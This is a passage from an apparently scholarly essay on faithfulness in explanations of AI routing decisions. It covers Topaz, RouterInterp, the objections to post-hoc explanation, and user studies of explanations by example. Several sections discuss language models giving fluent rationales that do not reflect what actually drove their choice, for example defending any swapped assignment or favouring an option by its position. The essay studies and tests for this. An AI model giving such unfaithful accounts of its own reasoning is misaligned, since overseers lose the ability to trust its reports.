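LLMRank, also from 2025, passes named features of the prompt, such as the type of task and signs of complexity, to a neural ranking model. Its explanations estimate how much each feature contributed to the ranking, but they do not state the rule the model used to produce it. They therefore have the same problem as the credit-refusal notices, where the method of dividing responsibility among interacting factors determined which reasons the applicant saw.

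### Topaz's formula and the summary written from it

Okamoto, Erol and Riedl (2026), in *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows*, present a router called Topaz for jobs that consist of several steps. It rates each model on eight skills, using results from public benchmarks. A language model then estimates which skills each step needs and how complex the step is. The match between model $m$ and step $t$ is

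$$\text{Match}_{m,t} = \sum_s \min\!\left(1, \frac{C_{m,s}}{k_t R_{t,s}}\right) R_{t,s},$$

where $C_{m,s}$ is the model's rating on skill $s$, $R_{t,s}$ the weight of that skill in the step and $k_t$ the step's complexity. Topaz balances this match against the model's price and logs the results.

A language model then turns the log, which records the rule's working, into the three or four sentences that the developer reads. It is instructed to leave out formulas, variables and raw numbers. Okamoto and colleagues argue that these texts reflect the decision logic because they come from the real scores, but one of their own examples shows how a summary of real scores can still be wrong.

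The example is a customer-support workflow with a step called "technical diagnosis". With cost ignored, Topaz chose Claude Opus 4.5 over Gemini 3 Pro, and the summary credited Claude's "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". But Topaz rates Gemini higher on logical reasoning, at 0.988 to Claude's 0.966. The published ratings and formula give these contributions to the match:

| Skill | Weight in the step | Claude | Gemini |
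|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.40 | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| Tool use | 0.30 | 0.208 | 0.201 |
| Summarization | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Instruction following | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.711 | 0.709 |

Logical reasoning counted against Claude. Tool use decided the contest, by a margin of 0.002 that the word "superior" hides.

The formula is easy to misread because a skill's weight only caps what that skill can add to the score. Multiplied out, the formula gives $\min(R_{t,s},\, C_{m,s}/k_t)$ for each skill. Below the cap, a point of tool use counts as much as a point of logical reasoning, even though their weights are 0.30 and 0.40. An ordinary weighted average of the ratings would have put Gemini ahead, by 0.979 to 0.973.

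The result also depends on a calibration factor of 0.2, by which Topaz multiplies every rating before calculating the match. Okamoto and colleagues chose it by hand, after trying nine values, to make the models' scores differ enough. With a factor of 0.1 or 0.3, the formula picks Gemini for this step. Anyone with the ratings can work this out, which is an advantage of an explicit formula, but a developer who reads only the summary would have no reason to try.

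The skill names need checking too. The summarization rating comes entirely from Search Arena, a benchmark in which people vote on answers from models that search the web. A model could do well there by finding better sources rather than summarizing better.

It isn't known how much accuracy Topaz loses by being readable. The evidence is a case study of which models Topaz picked, and it did not measure how well those models did the work.

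### Counting characters instead of naming concepts

The router in *Routing Without Embeddings* lets people inspect the step that Routesplain leaves opaque. It uses regular expressions, which are exact search patterns for text, to count 128 things such as digits, capitalised words and code punctuation. Anyone can check by hand that the login complaint, "The login page times out after two minutes and staff have to start again", contains no digits and one capitalised word.

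A language model generated the patterns in advance. To guide it, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another model's internal activity into features that people can often recognise. The language model used descriptions of related features to generate patterns that tracked how often those features were active. The patterns then stayed fixed, so no neural network runs when the router handles a question.

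Averaged over four benchmarks, this router scored 76.43%, against 76.41% for the best of ten neural embeddings and 73.50% for the best single model used on every question. Using readable inputs instead of embeddings therefore did not lower the average score. But the router turns the counts into a choice by averaging the predictions of 100 or 300 decision trees. A faithful explanation could list the exact counts, but the full rule would be too long for anyone to follow.

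A single decision tree is much easier to explain, since the router could print the few tests that led to its choice, such as "more than 12 digits" and "no code punctuation". Lu and colleagues also tried this, using trees with at most 128 end points, and the average score fell by about 1.3 points to 75.17%. A company that has to justify its assignments may find that loss acceptable in exchange for a rule people can follow.

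Even here, some feature names imply more than the features measure. A feature called `acad_prose_count` counts capitalised words, passages in parentheses and words of at least ten letters, so a complaint full of product names could score highly as academic prose. Five of the 128 features use the same pattern for capitalised words, so removing any one of them would reveal little, because the other four would still use it.

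Counting digits and capitals probably helps to choose a model partly because the counts indicate what kind of question it is. Lu and colleagues looked at which test questions the forest treated as most alike, and 68% of these neighbours came from the same source dataset, compared with 18% of random pairs. An explanation such as "many digits and short lines" can describe the decision accurately and still leave an operator with little idea why the chosen model should be good at the task.

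### Describing a router from the outside

Many large language models contain routers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several sub-networks called experts, and a router decides which of them will process each token. The decision rule is simple. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the router multiplies the token's internal representation by a table of weights to get one score for each of 32 experts, then picks the top four. An engineer can rerun this calculation exactly, but it explains very little to a person because the input numbers have no names.

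Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, try to supply the names afterwards. For each expert, their method:

1. uses a sparse autoencoder to find up to 45 features whose removal would, by estimate, most reduce the expert's chance of selection;
2. collects passages in which each feature was active, some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't;
3. has a language model write one description of when the router chooses that expert.

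A second language model then uses the description to predict, for new passages, whether the router sent any of the highlighted tokens to the expert. The score is F1, which combines the share of real cases that the model identifies with the share of its positive predictions that are right.

| | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp's descriptions | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| List of each expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
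| Always predicting "chosen" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The descriptions are clearly better than the token lists but far from complete. If 15 of 100 passages involve the expert, a typical description on gpt-oss-20b would match about ten of them and wrongly match about 11 of the other 85.

Scores like these mean little unless we know the share of positive cases in the test. An earlier method by Herbst and colleagues scored an F1 above 0.8 for most experts when half the passages were positive. Always predicting "chosen" would score 0.67 on that test. Lasy and colleagues ran a harder test, with 15% positive passages and stricter scoring, and the same method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b.

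The descriptions are hard to write partly because most experts don't specialise in a single subject. One expert responded both to instructions for C and C++ compilers and to herbs and spices. When the researchers sorted features into about 50 groups by meaning, the 20 that best predicted an expert in one layer of gpt-oss-20b fell into 11.3 groups on average. For an expert in a single subject, they would all have fallen into one group, and 20 random features would have fallen into about 16.6. A short label such as "the cooking expert" would therefore be wrong most of the time, and a fuller description has to list many unrelated conditions. Using 45 features per expert instead of 25 added about 90 tokens to the description but only about 0.03 to its score.

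A high score would also show only that a description predicts the routing, which it can do by naming something that merely accompanies the cause. If recipes usually contain fractions, "herbs and spices" might predict routing to an expert that responds to the fractions. Lasy and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing features according to their estimated effect on the router, but the language model that writes the description can still describe the wrong property of the passages. An engineer could check such a claim by replacing the herbs in a recipe with other ingredients, leaving the fractions unchanged, and rerunning the router.

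## The standard objections to explaining learning systems after the fact

RouterInterp's descriptions are post-hoc explanations, and researchers and philosophers have raised six standard objections to such explanations. Most of the objections arose from methods that rate an input's features, so whether they apply to explanations that cite cases depends on how the router works. The cases decide the outcome in a voting router, but a language model may or may not use the cases in its prompt, and some routers search for cases only after choosing an agent.

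### A complete explanation would be the model itself

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, treats an explanation as a second, simpler model that reproduces most of a black box's behaviour. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because one that always matched the black box could replace it. If the simpler model is wrong for one input in ten, a user who can't tell which inputs those are has reason to doubt every explanation it gives.

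A simple model can closely match a black box's predictions and still be wrong about how the black box makes them. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. These are correlated with race in the data, so a simple model that uses race could predict the black box's outputs fairly well. It would then attribute a prediction to race although the black box never used it. Rudin suspects that this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

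Defenders usually reply that science also relies on simplifications that aren't strictly true. The philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that explanation methods resemble the idealised models scientists use. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) answers Rudin by name and holds that a simplification can still give insight if its users know where it is inaccurate. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points, and physicists can rely on it because they know it fails at high pressure. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, also wants to relax the requirement that explanations be true. He argues that approximate models are the best way to understand a machine-learning model as a whole.

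That reply helps less with a single decision. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) separates objectual understanding (grasping a subject as a whole) from explanatory understanding (knowing why something is so). It concludes that post-hoc explanations can give a weak form of objectual understanding of a model but not explanatory understanding. A summary such as "login problems mostly go to agent B" could help a new operator even if it has exceptions, but the operator wouldn't learn from it why a particular login problem went to agent B. Routing explanations also rarely come with a statement of where they fail.

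For single decisions, I think a better reply is that a claim can be both simple and exactly true. For example, "Without case 305, the task would have gone to agent A" describes almost nothing of how the router works, but rerunning the router once without that case can confirm it.

Rudin also objects that a true explanation can leave out too much, which this reply doesn't address. She shows two nearly identical maps meant to show which parts of a picture an image classifier used. One is offered as evidence that the picture shows a Siberian husky, and the other as evidence that it shows a transverse flute. An operator can run a similar test on a routing decision by asking for the cases that support the losing agent. If that list looks just as good as the winner's, the winner's list doesn't explain the choice.

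The objection largely doesn't apply to a voting router, because the full list of votes is the last step of the computation, although the embeddings remain unexplained. A list of cases from a language model's prompt is a drastic simplification that will sometimes be wrong. Cases that a program finds after the choice, like race in Rudin's example, may correlate with the assignment without having influenced it. The appeal to idealisation doesn't work here, because a search that starts after the decision isn't a simplified version of it.

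### Convincing explanations of a model that has learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing the network had learned remained. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks memorised with more than 95% accuracy but which left them only guessing on new images. If a method explains what the original network had learned, the parts it highlights should change in both tests.

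Some methods passed, including plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals, produced almost the same pictures however many layers the researchers randomised. With two other methods, the parts that counted for and against the answer changed, but the outline of the bird was still visible, so a viewer might not have noticed the change. An edge detector, which involves no learning, produced pictures much like some of the explanations.

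*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that critics cite this result to argue that such explanations are mere rationalisations. However, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the checks on images that contained several objects, where the explanation had to pick out the one that determined the label.

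Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two faults in the check. Random noise gets an excellent score because two noisy pictures never resemble each other. Randomising the upper layers also leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful explanation should leave the lake unmarked before and after randomisation. When the researchers blurred the regions each method had marked and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than plain gradients. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should depend on what the model learned, but they object to using the check to rank methods.

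Newer tools have the same problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that, in many settings, sparse autoencoders applied to language models with random weights produced features with interpretability scores similar to those from trained models. RouterInterp also uses sparse autoencoders, so comparing its scores with those from a randomised router would make them easier to interpret.

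The most relevant version of the check concerns explanations by similar examples. In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) ranked training examples by their similarity to a new input, once with a trained model and once with a randomised one, and compared the rankings. A correlation near 0 means the ranking depends on the model, and a correlation of 1 means it does not. Cosine similarity between the raw inputs always gave 1, because it doesn't use the model. Cosine similarity between the activations of the network's last hidden layer passed the check, but cosine similarity over all the hidden layers together failed.

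The similar cases cited to explain a routing decision may not depend on what the router has learned. If a trained classifier picks the agent but an off-the-shelf embedding model finds the similar cases, the explanation will cite the same cases however the classifier was trained.

Hanawa and colleagues also tested plausibility by checking whether the most similar example belonged to the class that the model predicted. With influence functions, it did only 37.2% of the time on average, because they kept selecting a few extreme training examples. With the cosine between gradients, which the researchers recommend, it did 99.6% of the time. Part of that success comes from the formula itself, which uses the predicted class and so tends to raise the scores of examples from that class. The test would also count against an honest report of the vote on suspended users, where the closest case supported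 the agent that lost.

### The scrambled-router check

The equivalent check for a router has three steps:

1. Save the assignments and cited cases for several hundred recent tasks.
2. Scramble one part of the router.
3. Rerun the tasks and see whether the cited cases change.

The result depends on which part the engineer scrambles:

| Router | Part scrambled | Effect on the cited cases |
|---|---|---|
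| Voting router | Embedding model | They change |
| Voting router | Agents' names in the stored cases | They stay the same, but the vote totals change |
| Trained classifier, with a separate search by text similarity | Classifier | They stay the same |
| Keyword rule, then a search for a case that the chosen agent resolved | Rule | They change only if the agent changes |

Scrambling the names in the voting router leaves its citations unchanged, for the reason Binder and colleagues give. The search comes before the vote, so scrambling the vote can't affect it. The explanation is still faithful, because the cited cases did decide the new outcome. Unchanged citations are much more damaging for the classifier, because they show that the explanation would have looked the same if the classifier had learned nothing.

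The keyword router could pass a careless check. Suppose the scrambled rule sends the login complaint to agent C. The search program then finds a case that agent C resolved, so the citation changes even though no case has ever influenced this router. To catch this, the engineer should look only at tasks where the scrambled router chose the same agent as before. With eight agents and random choices, that would be about 100 of 800 tasks. If the citations are identical in all 100, they depend on which agent was chosen and not on how the rule chose it.

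The check therefore tests whether the citations depend on the router. An operator usually wants to know whether the routing choice depends on the citations, and finding that out still requires a leave-one-out test.

Engineers can't randomise the weights of a commercial language model, and the cases are already in the prompt before the model reads them anyway. They can instead change the agent named in the saved record to agent C and ask the model why it chose agent C. If the model defends that assignment as fluently as it defended the real one, its rationales can fit any outcome. An objection would be more encouraging, but it would show only that the model can judge an assignment, not that it reports its own reasons.

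### Methods that disagree and questions they can't answer

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. When they looked at the 11 words each method rated most important for a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to the same word less than a tenth of the time.

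Explanation methods agreed more when they rated large patches of an image than when they rated single pixels. The rank correlation was 0.90 between two methods that rated patches and 0.001 between two others that rated pixels. In 86% of responses to a separate survey about how people resolve such conflicts, the respondent either described an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or admitted to not knowing.

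Methods can disagree because they measure different things, as faithfulness tests can. One method may estimate the effect of a small change to the input, while another divides up the difference between this output and an average one. A user who knows which measurement matters can choose a method on that basis, but the survey suggests that few users choose this way.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that explanation methods agree more about them. More agreement would help users, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and put every pair in order, because equally good models may rely on different members of a correlated pair. A network trained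 on near-duplicate tickets could have the same problem, and an accurate explanation might have to list two of them as tied.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove something stronger about methods with two properties. A method is complete if its ratings $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over some comparison inputs:

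$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model only adds up separate effects, each feature gets the rating it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Suppose a router scores agent B only by the length of the ticket, and the score is 0.6 for this ticket and 0.5 on average. Completeness requires the rating for length to be +0.1, whether the score would rise or fall if the ticket were slightly longer.

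The theorem extends this to many features. For any two ways in which a model could behave near an input, a sufficiently flexible class contains models that behave in each way and get the same rating. Anyone who uses the rating to tell them apart is therefore limited by

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting an effect that exists, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly reporting that there is none. If a test has a sensitivity of 90%, its specificity can be at most 10%, so guessing without looking at the rating would do as well.

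This is a worst-case result, so it might not hold for ordinary trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only small changes sometimes did much better on tables of data, but were also close to guessing on images.

They also supply the best reply to their own theorem, which is to state the question precisely and then query the model. Suppose that the output can't change by more than the input does, and an engineer wants to know whether changing a feature by up to 5% can move the output by at least 1%. By their formula, $n$ random queries detect such an effect with probability

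$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2 \times 0.01}{0.05}\right)^n = 1 - 0.6^n,$$

so five queries detect it 92% of the time, with no false alarms. The cost rises steeply when several features change together. For ten features, they put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

The theorem doesn't cover a voting router's margin. The margin is a sum of scores, so each case's contribution to it is exact. However, the Shapley shares of a unanimous vote show a similar weakness, since each of the five cases got 0.2 although removing any one of them didn't change the result. There are only 32 ways to keep or remove five cases, so an engineer can directly query a language model that reads five cases by running the saved prompt with every combination, several times each if the model's answers vary. If a router looks up its cases after it has chosen, two search methods may cite different ones,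 but neither set affected the choice. The engineer should instead query the rule or classifier by changing the task's wording.

### Attention weights as a parallel to similarity scores

Attention is the closest precedent for similarity scores, because both put numerical weights on items that a program then combines. An attention step computes

$$\text{output} = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is the information from word $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is the weight on it. A voting router does much the same, with a similarity score as the weight and a vote for one agent as the information.

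Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights often fail to explain predictions. They took trained text classifiers, held everything else fixed, and searched for very different attention weights that gave almost the same predictions, which they often found. They argued that the actual weights can't be the reason for a prediction if other weights would have done equally well.

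Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that attention weights can provide an explanation, though not the only possible one. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them, as if the network could have produced any weights. They proposed other tests, including one that replaces the weights with equal ones. If the classifier does just as well, the task doesn't need attention. Another test gives the weights to a simple separate network to see whether they help it learn the task.

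In the vote on suspended users, all five cases scored between 0.80 and 1.00. Whatever their exact scores, the three backend cases would total at least 2.40 and the two security cases at most 2.00. The scores determined which cases voted, but after that they couldn't have changed the winner. The cases themselves did matter, because removing any one of the backend cases sends the task to the security agent. The fact that other weights would have produced the same result therefore counts against explaining the choice by the exact scores, but not against explaining it by the cases.

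Later work has mostly removed words instead of looking for alternative weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that Sofia Serrano and Noah Smith removed words in order of importance and observed how soon the prediction changed. Combining each weight with its gradient gave a better order than the weight alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) likewise removes a legal case's most-attended sentences and checks whether the predicted statutes change.

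*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) adds that a faithful weight needs the right size and the right sign, which shows whether a word counted for or against the answer. A similarity score has no such sign, so it can't show whether a case supported the choice.

People are poor judges of whether attention weights identify the words that influence a classifier. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019), raters compared a classifier's ordinary attention weights with weights trained to match the words people marked as important. They found the trained weights sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary ones 87.9% of the time. But searching for the most influential word in order of the trained weights took longer than searching in random order.

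When a language model makes the choice, the printed similarity score shows why a case was included in the prompt, not how much it influenced the decision. The model may give a case with a score of 0.81 more influence than one with 0.93. If the router searches for cases only after choosing, the score has no effect on the choice.

### Explanations chosen to suit the provider

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings from adversarial ones. Engineers debugging their own system want the most informative explanation they can get, but a bank that has refused a loan may prefer one that the applicant can't contest. A complicated model's decision usually has no single correct explanation, so the bank can choose among many defensible ones. On a standard credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found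 more than 100 different changes per person that would have reversed the decision.

An outside examiner can't easily dispute a provider's explanation, because there is no agreed correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that examiners would often learn more by testing the decisions directly. If society isn't willing to let a provider choose which explanation to give, the only solution they see is to ban black boxes for that use and require models that people can read.

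The best reply is that many explanations are used in cooperative settings, as Bordt and colleagues accept. A provider can also commit to one explanation procedure in advance, so that it can't choose a new one for each complaint. But the provider could still have picked that procedure because it tends to produce answers that suit the provider.

Routing has adversarial settings too, because a vendor that earns more from an expensive model has an interest in making each use of it look necessary. If customers can see a voting router's store and rule, they can recount the votes, which leaves the vendor little choice of explanation. The vendor's discretion is in how it designs the router. With a language model, the vendor controls what the rationale covers, so customers need the saved prompt to test it. The vendor has the most freedom when it looks for cases after the choice. If the chosen agent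 has resolved 40 roughly similar tasks, the vendor can cite any of them as a genuine precedent, even though none affected the assignment.

### People explain themselves afterwards too

The last objection is that the critics may themselves be wrong about the reasons for their own choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often don't know what influenced their choices. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only read about a situation often gave the same reasons as people who had been in it. They concluded that people often infer a plausible cause instead of observing the real one.

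John Zerilli and colleagues asked in 2019 whether it is a double standard to demand more explanation from machines than from people. We accept the kind of reasons people ordinarily give each other from a judge or a doctor, without expecting them to describe what happened in their brain. Zerilli and colleagues argue that similar reasons should often be enough from an algorithm.

The comparison is fair, but it is at least as good a reason to trust human explanations less. Institutions already treat human explanations with caution when the stakes are high. Courts cross-examine witnesses, and American rules require lenders who refuse a loan to state the factors actually considered, whether by a person or a program.

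Scale is one good reason to ask more of a router than of a human dispatcher. A biased dispatcher affects only the tickets they handle, while a router can repeat the same error across a whole company. Bordt and colleagues report that the European Commission made this point about AI, and they illustrate it with a system that decides tens of thousands of university admissions.

Another reason is that the evidence is much easier to get. An engineer can rerun a saved routing decision with the agents listed in a different order and see whether the choice changes, whereas researchers can't send the same shopper back to the same moment with the stockings rearranged.

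A voting router can already meet the higher standard by listing its votes. The language model is most like the shoppers, since it too can favour an option because of its position and then give a different reason. A program that searches for a precedent after a keyword rule has fired is in a weaker position than the shoppers, who were at least explaining their own choices.

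## What people learn from explanations by example

To find out what operators learn from a list of similar cases, researchers have to test the operators as well as the router, because an operator can learn nothing from an accurate explanation and can still decide well after reading an inaccurate one.

### What a study has to measure

Someone who knows why agent B got a task should be able to predict where a similar task will go, notice when an assignment is wrong, and say what change would have sent the task elsewhere. The first two can easily have other sources. An operator may predict that a login problem will go to agent B because login problems always do, and an experienced engineer may spot a bad assignment without reading the explanation. The third is harder without knowing what the choice depended on, and anyone can check the answer by rerunning the router with that change.

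In *Evaluating XAI* (2021), Jasper van der Waa and colleagues tested what people learned from explanations given by a system that advised on managing diabetes. Some people saw the rule behind each piece of advice, and others saw a past situation in which similar advice had turned out right or wrong. The rules made people somewhat better at naming the factor that had decided the advice, which people shown a past situation had to work out by comparison. Neither kind of explanation helped people predict what the system would advise next, and both made them more likely to follow wrong advice.

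### Preferring an explanation and deciding well with it

Many studies measure which explanations people like or trust. In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare explanations of neural networks that classified images, text, audio and sensor data. The workers preferred examples in every domain except judging the sentiment of a text, where they preferred highlighted words. These preferences matter to a company that wants operators to read its explanations, but people can prefer a format just because it is easy to read.

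People's ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw something and a neural network guesses what it is. When the network failed to recognize a drawing, some users saw other people's drawings of the same thing. These users felt they understood the system better and rated it as more capable, even though it had just failed.

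Other users saw drawings that resembled theirs but showed something else. This did not always improve their opinion of the network, possibly because it exposed the network's limits. These comparisons could well be more useful than examples that make the network look good to someone trying to learn why it failed.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether preference predicts good decisions. Participants saw photographs of meals and answered questions about their fat content. A simulated AI explained its own answers with either four photographs of meals it classed as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

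In a proxy task, which is an artificial exercise that stands in for the real one, 183 people guessed what the AI would answer. In the real task, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves, and 65 of them had the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation. The results for those who saw both kinds were:

| | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people guessing the AI's answer | 62% | 38% |
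| Preferred by people judging the meals | 37% | 63% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct judgements when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, they preferred and trusted the explanation that left them worse at catching the AI's errors, so a team that asked operators which format they liked could choose the wrong one. Having people guess the AI's answer didn't reveal the difference either, since they were right 64% of the time with both formats.

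Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the real task lets people skip studying an explanation, while the proxy task forces them to study it. They also watched 11 people do the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Speaking may have made them think harder about the explanations.

Explanations raised overall accuracy in the real task from 68% to 74%, but someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75%. The AI was also simulated, so its explanations could not reflect a real computation.

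### When the examples look right and the answer is wrong

Nearest examples have compared well with heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a network's output. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 members of the public to judge whether a network had labelled an image correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training images with the same label. The network had mislabelled two-thirds of the images in the pool, half of those because the researchers had altered the image to cause an error.

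| | Everyday images | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Heat map (GradCAM) | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Heat map that ignores the network (SOD) | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday images, the examples let people notice when the pictured object was plainly different from others with that label. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with examples than with the confidence score alone, because the examples for altered images often showed a breed almost identical to the true one. Few people can tell a mountain dog from a Gordon setter, so the resemblance led them to accept the wrong label. With unaltered dog photographs in their usual mix, the examples gave the best result of any method, 82.9%, compared with 81.1% for a fixed confidence cutoff with no person involved.

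The SOD heat map highlights whatever stands out in a picture, without using the network that chose the label. People who saw it did about as well as those who saw GradCAM, which does use that network. People's accuracy on this task therefore doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful to the network.

The program that looked up the examples searched only images with the predicted label, much as the keyword router's search program searches only cases that the chosen agent resolved. In a 2024 follow-up, Giang Nguyen and colleagues showed people examples from several of the most likely labels. People then relied less on wrong predictions and made more accurate decisions, which is evidence for printing the rejected agents' closest cases too.

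Explanations that come from the computation itself can also mislead people. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 950 participants in total. Some of the studies tested ProtoPNet, the bird classifier whose similarity scores could shift with faint noise or image compression. Participants saw the matches between a photograph and the stored patches, without the species names, and said whether they believed the prediction. They believed 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the wrong ones.

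With ProtoTree, a decision tree that tests for a stored image patch at each branch, participants believed 66% of the correct predictions and 63% of the wrong ones, so the explanations barely helped them tell the two apart. When participants had to pick the correct prediction from four, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing.

The participants also rated how alike the matched patches were. Kim and colleagues found a correlation of 0.06 between these ratings and the network's scores for ProtoTree, and no significant relationship for ProtoPNet. According to Microsoft's design guidance, a common pitfall of explaining by example is using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users.

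These figures don't establish that the explanations caused the misplaced belief, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. With the species names hidden, such a group would have had nothing to judge. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that HIVE asked for ratings too finely graded to be reliable and hid the networks' own scores from participants. The results therefore don't show how people would use a similarity score printed beside each match.

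*Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) studies a twin system, in which a separate search finds cases to explain a neural network's decision. In two experiments with 349 people, those who saw similar cases rated the network's mistakes as more correct than people who saw none did. Trust in the network fell once its error rate rose above about 4%. Eoin Kenny and colleagues published a series of three such studies in 2021, with error rates between 3% and 60%.

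Readers may have a good reason to rate a mistake more kindly after seeing examples. If a handwritten 8 was classified as a 3 and looks like many of the 3s in the training data, those examples show that the mistake was understandable. But an operator has to notice that a task has gone to the wrong agent before they can move it, and they are less likely to notice if they view the mistake sympathetically.

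### Showing how the system did on the examples

Examples that include the system's past mistakes can also warn a reader. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, gave 26 people one of two tasks. Half judged from a personal profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from a short biography. Participants answered 16 questions alone, then again with an AI's help. For eight of the questions, they saw how much each feature had counted toward the AI's prediction, and for the other eight, they saw the two most similar people in the training data, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

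| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| AI with feature weights | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| AI with two examples | 71.1% | 71.2% |
| AI alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |

With examples, people did better than either they or the AI did alone. They couldn't have achieved this by copying the true answers of the two neighbours, which would have given about 60% accuracy. The published counts suggest where much of the benefit came from. Taking both tasks together, people faced 78 wrong predictions with examples beside them:

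| The AI's predictions for the two examples | Questions | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 33 | 9 |
| One right | 22 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 23 | 20 |

People nearly always overruled the AI's mistakes when it had also failed on both neighbours, but usually accepted them when it had succeeded on both. Failure on both neighbours was a reliable warning in this sample, because it never occurred when the AI answered the question correctly. The examples helped in other ways too. One participant learned from a neighbour's biography that an organisation was connected with teaching and changed a guess of "psychologist" to "teacher", which a list of word weights might not have prompted.

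Routing explanations usually omit this information. The login record cites a case that agent B resolved, and a program that searches for supporting precedents will never cite one that agent B failed. A more useful record would list the nearest cases whatever their outcome and state which agent the router chose for each. If agent B had failed the two nearest tasks, an operator would have good reason to step in.

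The table makes the size of the gain look more certain than it is. Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory, and for income the effect of examples fell just short of statistical significance. Participants also thought aloud while using the AI, which may have made them more attentive than an operator working through a queue.

Participants also saw far more AI errors than usual, because the researchers chose questions so that the AI was wrong on 6 of every 16. On ordinary data, it was right 80.8% of the time for income and 75.4% for professions. If people had handled its right and wrong predictions on ordinary data as they did in the study, they would have scored about 81% and 76%. The examples would still have helped them, but they would have been only about as accurate as the AI alone.

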